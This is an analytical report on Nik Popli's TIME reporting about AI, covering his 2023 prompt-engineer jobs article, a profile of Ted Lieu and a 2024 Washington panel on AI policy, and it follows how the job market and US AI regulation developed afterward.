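# Nik Popli's TIME reporting on OpenAI, AI companies and Washington AI policy

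## Who is Nik Popli, and has Popli stated views on AI?

Nik Popli is a staff writer in TIME magazine's Washington, D.C., bureau. Popli covers Congress, the White House and national politics, according to the TIME profile *Nik Popli*. AI has occasionally come up in Popli's work, though it is not one of those beats.

At least three TIME articles on AI appear to be Popli's, all from a span of about a year:

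- **14 April 2023.** Popli (2023), in *The AI Job That Pays Up to $335K*, reported on the hiring of prompt engineers, workers who write and refine the instructions for generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, audio or video on request).
- **7 September 2023.** TIME ran a short profile of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California who works on AI bills, in its first TIME100 AI list of influential people in the field.
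- **27 April 2024.** Popli (2024), in *U.S. Government Needs to ‘Get It Right’ on Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a panel discussion that TIME held in Washington.

The prompt engineer article and the panel report carry Popli's byline. The attribution of the Lieu profile is slightly weaker because it rests on the closing line, which invites readers to write to Popli. The profile's date is that of the whole list, which TIME's editor in chief, Sam Jacobs, introduced on 7 September 2023 in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. The prompt engineer article has a second title, *How to Get a Six-Figure Job as an AI Prompt Engineer*, so it could be counted twice by mistake.

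### How much of Popli's work concerns AI

Very little of Popli's reporting appears to be about AI. Between 3 June and 29 July 2026, TIME published fifteen stories by Popli, and none was about AI. Twelve ran in the Politics section and three in World. Popli wrote about the Senate race in Michigan, the Supreme Court's ruling on birthright citizenship, the war with Iran and the arena built at the White House for a UFC fight.

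Fifteen stories in eight weeks is nearly a hundred a year. At that pace, Popli would have written around three hundred stories between April 2023 and the end of July 2026, and three AI articles would be about one percent of them. This estimate is rough, because one summer may not be typical and some AI articles may be missing from the count. But even nine AI articles would be only about three percent.

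TIME's topic pages are not much help in finding the missing ones. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence*, a topic page from mid-2024, lists twenty stories, and the dated ones run from 20 March to 6 June of that year. It omits Popli's panel report of 27 April, probably because TIME gave the report the keywords "Tech" and "TIME100 Talks" but not "AI", and none of the stories it does list is by Popli. Popli also wrote none of the fifteen stories from July 2026 on *AI*, a newer TIME topic page, but this is weak evidence that Popli wasn't covering AI.

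A TIME staffing memo of 31 August 2026 is better evidence. It lists who covers AI and announces new hires (TIME, 2026). Two of the correspondents, Andrew Chow and Naomi Nix, work from Washington, and Nix's assignment includes regulation and the political influence of technology companies. The memo does not mention Popli, who therefore does not seem to be one of TIME's regular AI policy reporters in Washington. A reporter who covers Congress will still encounter AI whenever Congress takes it up.

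### Reporting and opinion

The data behind TIME's web articles includes a field that distinguishes opinion pieces, in which the author argues a position, from news reports, which present facts and other people's views. The field reads "opinion: false" for both Popli's prompt engineer article and the panel report.

By comparison, Wang (2026) wrote in *AI Arrived at the Worst Possible Moment*, an essay in TIME's Ideas section, that "we are building the most sophisticated cognitive technology in human history" at a time when public trust is badly fractured. TIME marks the essay "opinion: true". The claim can safely be treated as Wang's own belief because Wang is the one making it.

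The "opinion: false" label on Popli's two articles is modest evidence of neutrality but doesn't guarantee it. TIME also puts that label on a memo about its AI hires, in which its editors praise their own team. The label shows only that TIME did not publish Popli's articles as arguments. Any evidence of Popli's own views has to come from the text.

The quotations in the text are a poor guide to Popli's own views on AI. When Popli quotes Shalanda Young, then President Biden's budget director, warning that the government must not get AI wrong, Popli vouches for Young having said it, but the article takes no position on whether Young was right. In the prompt engineer article, Popli cannot agree with everyone quoted, because they include both enthusiasts for the new job and an academic who doubts that it will last.

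The choice of subject is slightly better evidence of Popli's views, since reporters propose stories and decide whom to call. But editors also assign stories, and sometimes the employer supplies the event. The 2024 panel was TIME's own. Another TIME journalist, Brian Bennett, interviewed the panelists, and Popli wrote up what they said. The headline's call for the government to "get it right" is in quotation marks because it borrows the panel's language. Three articles on three different subjects don't reveal Popli's views, though fifty that all leaned the same way might.

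### What Popli has said in the first person

Searches on Popli's name turn up no first-person statement about AI risk, AI regulation or AI companies. Popli may still have stated views on AI in public, because these searches can easily miss a remark in a podcast, a talk or a post on X, where Popli has an account.

The closest thing to a stated view on AI is a handful of sentences in which Popli makes a judgment without attributing it to anyone. In 2023, Popli wrote that it was "too soon to tell how big prompt engineering will become". The TIME profile of Lieu quotes the congressman on how far AI will reshape society, then adds that Lieu "would know", citing his computer science degree. In 2024, Popli wrote that the federal government "might not have the best track record" of keeping up with new technology.

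These remarks are mild and do not amount to a position. People who want faster regulation and people who think the government would regulate badly could both cite the line about the government's record. Popli does not say in these remarks how dangerous AI is, what Congress should do about it or whether any AI company deserves trust.

In the panel report, Popli wrote of AI that "most lawmakers agree that it poses significant dangers if left unregulated". This is a claim about opinion in Congress, and it does not show whether Popli agrees. The line is especially easy to misuse because, without its first three words, it reads as Popli's own warning.

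Readers may also mistakenly credit Popli with several prominent TIME stories on these subjects that other people wrote. Solcyré Burga wrote about the 2024 letter from employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Billy Perrigo wrote the preview of President Trump's 2025 AI strategy, and Alex Heath conducted the August 2026 interviews at OpenAI. Stories set in Washington are the easiest to confuse, because Popli is a politics reporter in the Washington bureau. For example, Will Henshall wrote the article on AI lobbying in the capital that TIME published three days after Popli's panel report.

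## What did Popli report about AI jobs in 2023, and how has it held up?

Popli's article of 14 April 2023 described a new job, prompt engineer, that paid six-figure salaries and seemed open to people with little technical training. Three and a half years later, the doubts Popli quoted have held up better than the headline. Few employers advertise for prompt engineers, though many want the skill as part of another job.

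### What a prompt engineer did

Popli introduced the job through Anna Bernstein, then a 29-year-old prompt engineer at Copy.ai, a generative AI company in New York. Bernstein wrote instructions in ordinary English, not code, and fed them into the back end of AI tools so the tools would produce a blog post or sales email with the right tone and accurate information. If the results needed work, she typed more instructions.

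Bernstein had studied English and worked as a copywriter and historical research assistant. When she joined Copy.ai in September 2021, about a year before ChatGPT became famous, the company wasn't sure the role could exist. Her career shows that someone with no technical background could do the work, but not whom employers wanted by 2023. Popli did not report what she earned.

### The figures

LinkedIn told TIME that posts referring to "generative AI" had increased 36-fold in a year, and that job postings containing "GPT", the name of OpenAI's family of large language models, had risen by 51% between 2021 and 2022.

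Neither figure counts prompt engineers. Popli doesn't specify whether the "posts" were job advertisements or anything LinkedIn members wrote, and he gives no starting number for the 36-fold rise. Almost all of the 51% rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The figures do support Popli's broader claim that demand for AI workers was growing, and that claim has held up well. The World Economic Forum (2026) reported 1.3 million new roles such as AI engineers and data annotators.

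The salaries came from job listings:

| Employer | Job | Top salary | Technical background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude | Prompt engineer and librarian | $335,000 | Basic programming skills |
| Klarity, which automates document review | Machine learning engineer | $230,000 | Machine learning, judging by the job title |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm | Prompt engineering job | $212,000 | Over three years of implementing machine learning models |

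### Does the headline match the evidence?

The headline's claim that "You Don't Need a Computer Engineering Background" is a stretch for two of the three listings. Klarity wanted a machine learning engineer who could also write prompts, and Booz Allen's top salary was for people with years of machine learning experience.

Fortune had already covered Anthropic's listing twice. Thier (2023), in *Someone with a ‘hacker spirit’ can earn over $300,000*, gave the full salary range of $175,000 to $335,000 and wrote that the work called for someone "adept in programming". Popli gave only the top of the range. Pringle (2023), in *Want to land one of A.I.’s lucrative six-figure roles?*, reported that Anthropic asked for basic programming skills but encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every requirement. The photo caption in Popli's article also mentions basic programming skills.

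The headline effectively pairs Anthropic's top salary with Bernstein's background, and nobody in the article has both. It is still defensible if read literally, since an applicant to Anthropic could probably do without a computer engineering degree, and someone might have been paid $335,000. Popli may not have written the headline, because editors often do, but the article's first sentence makes the same pairing, with "six-figure salaries" in place of the exact sum.

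Popli was not alone in this. The Washington Post ran a story in February 2023 titled "Tech's hottest new job: AI whisperer. No coding required", which the programmer Simon Willison linked to on his blog (Willison, 2023). Pringle's headline went further than TIME's and cited experts as saying there were "no technical skills required".

CFO Brew's *So long, prompt engineers* (August 2023) opens with the TIME article's other title, "How to Get a Six-Figure Job as an AI Prompt Engineer", as its first example of breathless coverage. TIME for Kids published *This AI Job Is Hot*, a version for young readers credited to Popli and adapted by its editors. It keeps the $335,000 salary and the warnings that the job might not last, but omits Klarity and Booz Allen, the original's best evidence that employers wanted technical people.

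### Whom Popli quoted

Popli quoted four people at length, and three of them had some stake in the subject. Bernstein held the job and defended its value. Karin Kimbrough was chief economist at LinkedIn, which makes money from recruitment and had supplied the article's demand data. She advised employers to look at skills instead of degrees and past job titles.

Rob Lennon, who sold courses in prompt engineering, had the most direct financial interest. Prices ranged from $150 to $3,970 for custom training and certification, and around 2,000 students had taken the courses, which would have brought in about $300,000 even at the lowest price. Popli printed the prices, so readers could see the interest, but called Lennon "an expert in prompt engineering" without explaining what the expertise was.

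Ethan Mollick, an associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who had no obvious stake, advised readers to experiment with large language models on their own instead of taking a course.

The main gap is that Popli quoted no employers beyond the text of their job listings. Pringle interviewed one, Peter Pru of Ecommerce Empire Builders, who had trained two prompt engineers on six-figure pay. Pru valued diverse backgrounds but also called a "solid" technical background important. A similar interview would have helped Popli's readers judge how many of these jobs were really open to them.

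### The two warnings

Mollick told Popli that it was "not clear that prompt engineering is going to matter long-term", because AI programs were getting better at anticipating what users need and at generating prompts themselves. He also wondered whether it took any special skill, or just many hours with chatbots.

Lennon estimated that only about 500 people could do these jobs, which explained the "insane salaries". Lennon warned that pay could fall because 50,000 people would be able to do them in six months. The warning also promoted Lennon's courses, since it gave people a reason to enroll immediately. If 2,000 students had taken the courses, the estimate implies that most of them couldn't do the job.

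### What happened to the job

Searches for prompt engineer roles on the job site Indeed peaked in April 2023, the month Popli's article appeared. They rose from two per million in January to 144 per million in April, then fell to about 20 to 30, according to People Matters, citing the Wall Street Journal. These figures measure only job seekers' interest, and articles like Popli's may have prompted some of the searches.

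A count of job openings is better evidence. In *Prompt Engineer*, Vu and Oppenlaender (2025) collected LinkedIn postings for five exact job titles in data and AI from 60 countries on 7 April 2025, almost exactly two years after Popli's article. Of 20,662 postings, 72 were for prompt engineers, or about 0.35%, against 8,272 for data engineers. The prompt engineering jobs were often technical, and Python, a programming language, came up 33 times in the skills they listed. A single day's count can't show a decline, but it shows that the job was rare well after the excitement of 2023.

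Employers weren't planning to create many more prompt engineer jobs. In early 2025, Microsoft commissioned a survey that asked 31,000 workers about the new roles their companies were considering. Prompt engineer is not among the ten most popular roles in Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), and Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* put it second from the bottom of the full list. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing executive, said of the forecast that prompt engineer would be the hot job, "It's not turning out to be true at all" (Entrepreneur's *AI Just Took Over the Hottest Job…in AI*). Microsoft sells AI assistants and would like customers to believe that they need no specialist to operate them. Still, Indeed's data supports the same conclusion. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, told Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the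 next big thing*, that prompt engineering is a good skill to have but "not an entire title".

It is hard to say how far advertisements for the job have fallen. Januschewsky (2026), in *Ist Prompt Engineering tot?*, found three estimates of the decline, roughly 30%, 40% and 79%. All came from blogs whose methods Januschewsky could not check, and none deserves much trust.

The work mostly moved into other jobs. Shrivastava has said that employers fold it into roles such as machine learning engineer, TechSpot reported in 2025. Klarity's listing had already combined the work with a broader role in 2023, so the least fitting example in Popli's article was the closest to what later happened.

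Anthropic is a partial exception, because it kept the title and raised the pay. Anthropic's *Prompt Engineer, Agent Prompts & Evals* (2026), posted on 3 February, offered $320,000 to $405,000. The bottom of that range is close to the top of the 2023 Anthropic range that made TIME's headline. But Anthropic now required at least five years of software engineering experience. Anthropic's *Prompt Engineer, Claude Code*, which offered a similar salary, was also for an experienced coder, who would manage the instructions behind the company's programming tool.

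### What happened to the skill

Mollick's doubt looks weaker for prompt engineering as a skill. KDnuggets' *The AI Skills That Actually Show Up in Job Postings Right Now*, from October 2026, reports that prompt engineering appeared in 7% of job postings in one large dataset, and that the tech job site Dice found demand for it had grown 253% in a year. KDnuggets adds that employers are not hiring standalone prompt engineers, and compares the skill to proficiency in Excel.

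In 2025, Fore reported that generative AI terms of any kind appeared in only 0.3% of postings on Indeed. Growth may explain part of the gap between 0.3% and 7%, but the two datasets probably cover different sorts of jobs. Demand may also be moving beyond basic skills. Workday, which makes HR software, found that demand for basic AI skills in job advertisements fell 25% within months while demand for deeper ones jumped, according to Walla's *Everyone Learned to Write Prompts* (2026), an article in Hebrew.

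Mollick's reasons have held up better than the conclusion. One was that AI would learn to write its own prompts. Januschewsky describes an experiment at the software company VMware in which models optimized their own prompts in hours instead of days, and almost always beat the best prompt people had found by hand. Crouse (2025) explains in *Forget Prompt Engineering* that newer models also ask users follow-up questions, which makes the first prompt matter less.

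Mollick also worried that people would believe in "a magical secret to prompting", and later helped to test the idea. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that being polite to a model sometimes improved its answers and sometimes made them worse, and that the effect was hard to predict. Mollick co-wrote that report, but other work agrees. Januschewsky cites a study by Imran Khan, an independent researcher, of a strict prompt template for mathematics problems. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the template scored 97%, compared with 93% for a simple request to think step by step. With the newer GPT-5, the template scored 94%, the same as the problem with no added instructions, while the step-by-step request scored 96%. This was one study of one subject, and the GPT-4o test used only 100 problems, but the results fit Mollick's warning to Popli's readers that prompts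 that work today may not work in the future.

Prompting still has some value. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on how to supply AI systems with the right information, calls competent prompting a baseline skill and says it is a mistake to declare prompt engineering dead. It also says the mythology around prompting "sells courses".

Lennon's forecast is harder to judge. Nobody seems to have counted how many people could do the job in October 2023, when the six months were up, so the figure of 50,000 can't be checked. The evidence on pay is mixed. In France, prompt engineers earn the least of 12 technical AI jobs in a survey by the recruiter Silkhom, averaging 49,700 euros against 86,800 for AI researchers (Journal du Net's *De 50 000 à 115 000 euros par an* (2026)). But *Despite fears AI will kill jobs* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that 72% of employers told the recruiter Robert Half they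 would pay more for AI skills in general. Anthropic's salaries aren't clear evidence either way, because they now also pay for years of software engineering experience.

Lennon was probably right that the rush would not last, but partly wrong about why. Lennon expected many newly qualified people to compete for the jobs, but most employers never created them. They gave the work to existing staff or to engineers who could also do much else.

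## What has Popli reported about OpenAI, AI companies and AI policy in Washington?

Popli's two known articles on AI policy in Washington, the Lieu profile and the panel report, are short and deal mainly with whether the US government can regulate AI well.

Searches found no article by Popli about OpenAI or any other AI company. The closest is his article on prompt engineers, which covers Anthropic only as an employer. The searches also found nothing by him on the 2023 Senate testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or on federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Nor did they find anything on AI money in super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. The searches may have missed some older articles.

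Some of Popli's TIME colleagues did cover OpenAI. Perrigo's *What to Know About 'Stargate,' OpenAI's New Venture Announced by President Trump* (2025) covers a $500 billion plan to build data centers. Will Henshall profiled OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023).

### Ted Lieu's plans for regulating AI

In January 2023, Lieu asked ChatGPT to write a congressional resolution in his own style supporting AI regulation, and he introduced it unedited. The TIME profile calls this the first piece of federal legislation written by AI. That description is generous, because the resolution only stated an opinion and could not have become law.

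Lieu's other proposals had more substance. He and Representative Anna Eshoo wanted a bipartisan commission of experts to study AI and recommend rules. He had also co-introduced a bill to stop AI from launching a nuclear weapon by itself, and another to limit the use of facial recognition. His approach was to legislate on a few specific dangers immediately and let experts work out the rest.

Popli asked Lieu whether more regulation would hurt American companies competing with China. Lieu said the US should avoid rules that harm innovation if other countries aren't adopting them, "unless we actually have to". The profile gives no example of a rule he would reject for this reason, so it is hard to tell how much regulation he would give up.

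The passage on Europe is the weakest. Popli writes that Lieu doesn't think the US is behind on regulation, even compared with the European Union, whose Parliament had passed a broad AI bill that summer. But the supporting quotation is about technology. Lieu says the US leads in generative AI because few countries or companies can afford the chips and power it needs. Popli doesn't point out that a country can lead in building AI and still be behind in regulating it.

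Europe is now ahead on regulation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale. It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

Lieu got part of what he wanted in February 2024, when the House set up an AI task force with him as co-chair, though its members were politicians rather than outside experts. In July 2025 he was still arguing that "we should look to Congress" for AI rules, according to Insights Association's *Setting Regulatory Guardrails for AI*.

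### The 2024 panel

TIME held the panel on 26 April 2024, ahead of the White House Correspondents' Dinner. The travel company Booking.com sponsored the event, as the article discloses in its last line. Popli quotes three panelists: Shalanda Young, President Biden's budget director; Van Jones, a CNN host who founded a nonprofit that fights poverty and prison overcrowding; and Michael Allen, a national security official under President George W. Bush.

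Popli reports that the panel "expressed optimism" that the government would finally get AI right, but the quotations are gloomier. Young warns that the government was "already behind the tech boom" and asks how it could keep the public's trust if it failed again.

**Government use of AI.** Young was particularly worried that the government would make mistakes in its own use of AI. She was partly responsible for that use, and a month earlier her office had issued rules for how federal agencies use AI. Popli doesn't mention the rules, though they would have helped readers judge whether the government was using AI properly.

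Jones feared that algorithms trained on biased data would make biased decisions, especially about vulnerable people. Popli gives no example of such a decision and doesn't say what kind of law might prevent one.

Allen wanted a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in every decision involving AI, especially in national security. The article does not specify how much that person would have to do, so someone given five seconds to approve a machine's recommendation could technically count. Lieu's nuclear bill was a more concrete version of the same idea.

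Asked how Republicans and Democrats could work together on AI, Young pointed to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip manufacturing, and to funding for the National Science Foundation. She attributed this cooperation to a shared focus on China. But both examples involve spending money, and the parties could agree to fund research while still disagreeing about whether to restrict AI companies.

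When asked how soon Americans could expect more guardrails, Young gave no timeline but said that some in Congress wanted a new independent agency to advise lawmakers on AI. Popli doesn't say who was proposing the agency or whether it had a realistic chance of being created.

Popli adds that Congress had passed no major AI legislation and that the White House had acted instead. Biden had signed an executive order setting guidelines for companies that train and test AI models, and had told agencies to vet future AI products for national security risks. Popli doesn't mention an executive order's main weakness, which is that the next president can cancel it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

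### What happened after the panel

The panel's optimism looks misplaced so far. Schmidt, in *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*, describes states regulating AI themselves because there was no comprehensive federal law. Several major state laws took effect on 1 January 2026. In August 2026, Knapp (2026), who works for an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, was still calling for a federal framework in *Congress needs an AI framework now*.

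Much of the fight in Washington has been over whether states may regulate AI, which neither of Popli's articles discusses. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their states' rules were valuable, and some objected that the ban put popular internet grants at risk. That December, Trump signed an order directing legal challenges to state AI laws and making some federal grants depend on compliance, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

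Young was right that China would hold Congress's attention. By mid-2025 the AI race with China was the dominant concern there, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*. R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, contrasts this with 2023, when fear of AI led to sweeping calls for regulation. The concern that Young hoped would bring the parties together grew stronger, but comprehensive regulation didn't follow. Allen better anticipated the difficulty when he asked how the US could regulate AI and still stay ahead of its adversaries.

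### Whom Popli quotes

Popli's three known AI articles quote eight people at any length:

| Group | Prompt engineers (2023) | Lieu profile (2023) | Panel report (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or business | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Government | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Academic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Campaign group or nonprofit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Affected worker | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Allen counts as a business source because he was managing director of Beacon Global Strategies, which advises companies on national security. Popli doesn't explain what Beacon does, but readers would want to know because some of its clients might gain or lose from the policies Allen discussed.

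The two policy articles quote no AI researchers and nobody from an AI company, though the companies had views on regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the top request from Altman and other technology executives was to remove regulation that they said held back their firms, according to a photo caption in Knapp's article.

The policy articles also don't quote any Republican then in office. Lieu is a Democrat, Young worked for a Democratic president, and Allen had left government years earlier. This matters most for the panel report, where only Young argues that the parties can cooperate. A Republican member of Congress could have told Popli whether support for competing with China extended to regulating American companies.

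These gaps are partly due to the formats. A profile for a list of influential people is mostly about its subject, and TIME had already chosen the panelists. Still, Popli could have quoted people who weren't on the panel in his report on it.

### AI risk as a political problem

In both policy articles, Popli treats AI risk mainly as a test of whether the government is competent. According to the Lieu profile, Congress has to understand AI before it can regulate it, and only three of its 535 members have a computer science degree. According to the panel report, the government has been slow to deal with new technology before and might be slow again. Lieu's commission and the agency Young described were both attempts to get Congress better advice.

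Popli writes little about how AI systems might cause harm. The only technical explanation of a risk in either article is Jones's one-sentence point about biased data. Nobody discusses whether companies can reliably control the systems they build, although Lieu, in his nuclear bill, and Allen, in his call for human oversight, both assume that AI shouldn't be trusted with some decisions.

The articles also cover little political conflict. They report that Congress was struggling to regulate AI, but don't identify any lawmakers who opposed regulation or any companies that lobbied against it. Popli writes that lawmakers lack consensus on how to tackle the dangers of AI, but doesn't say what the competing positions are. These omissions are the articles' main shortcoming, and neither article carries a correction.
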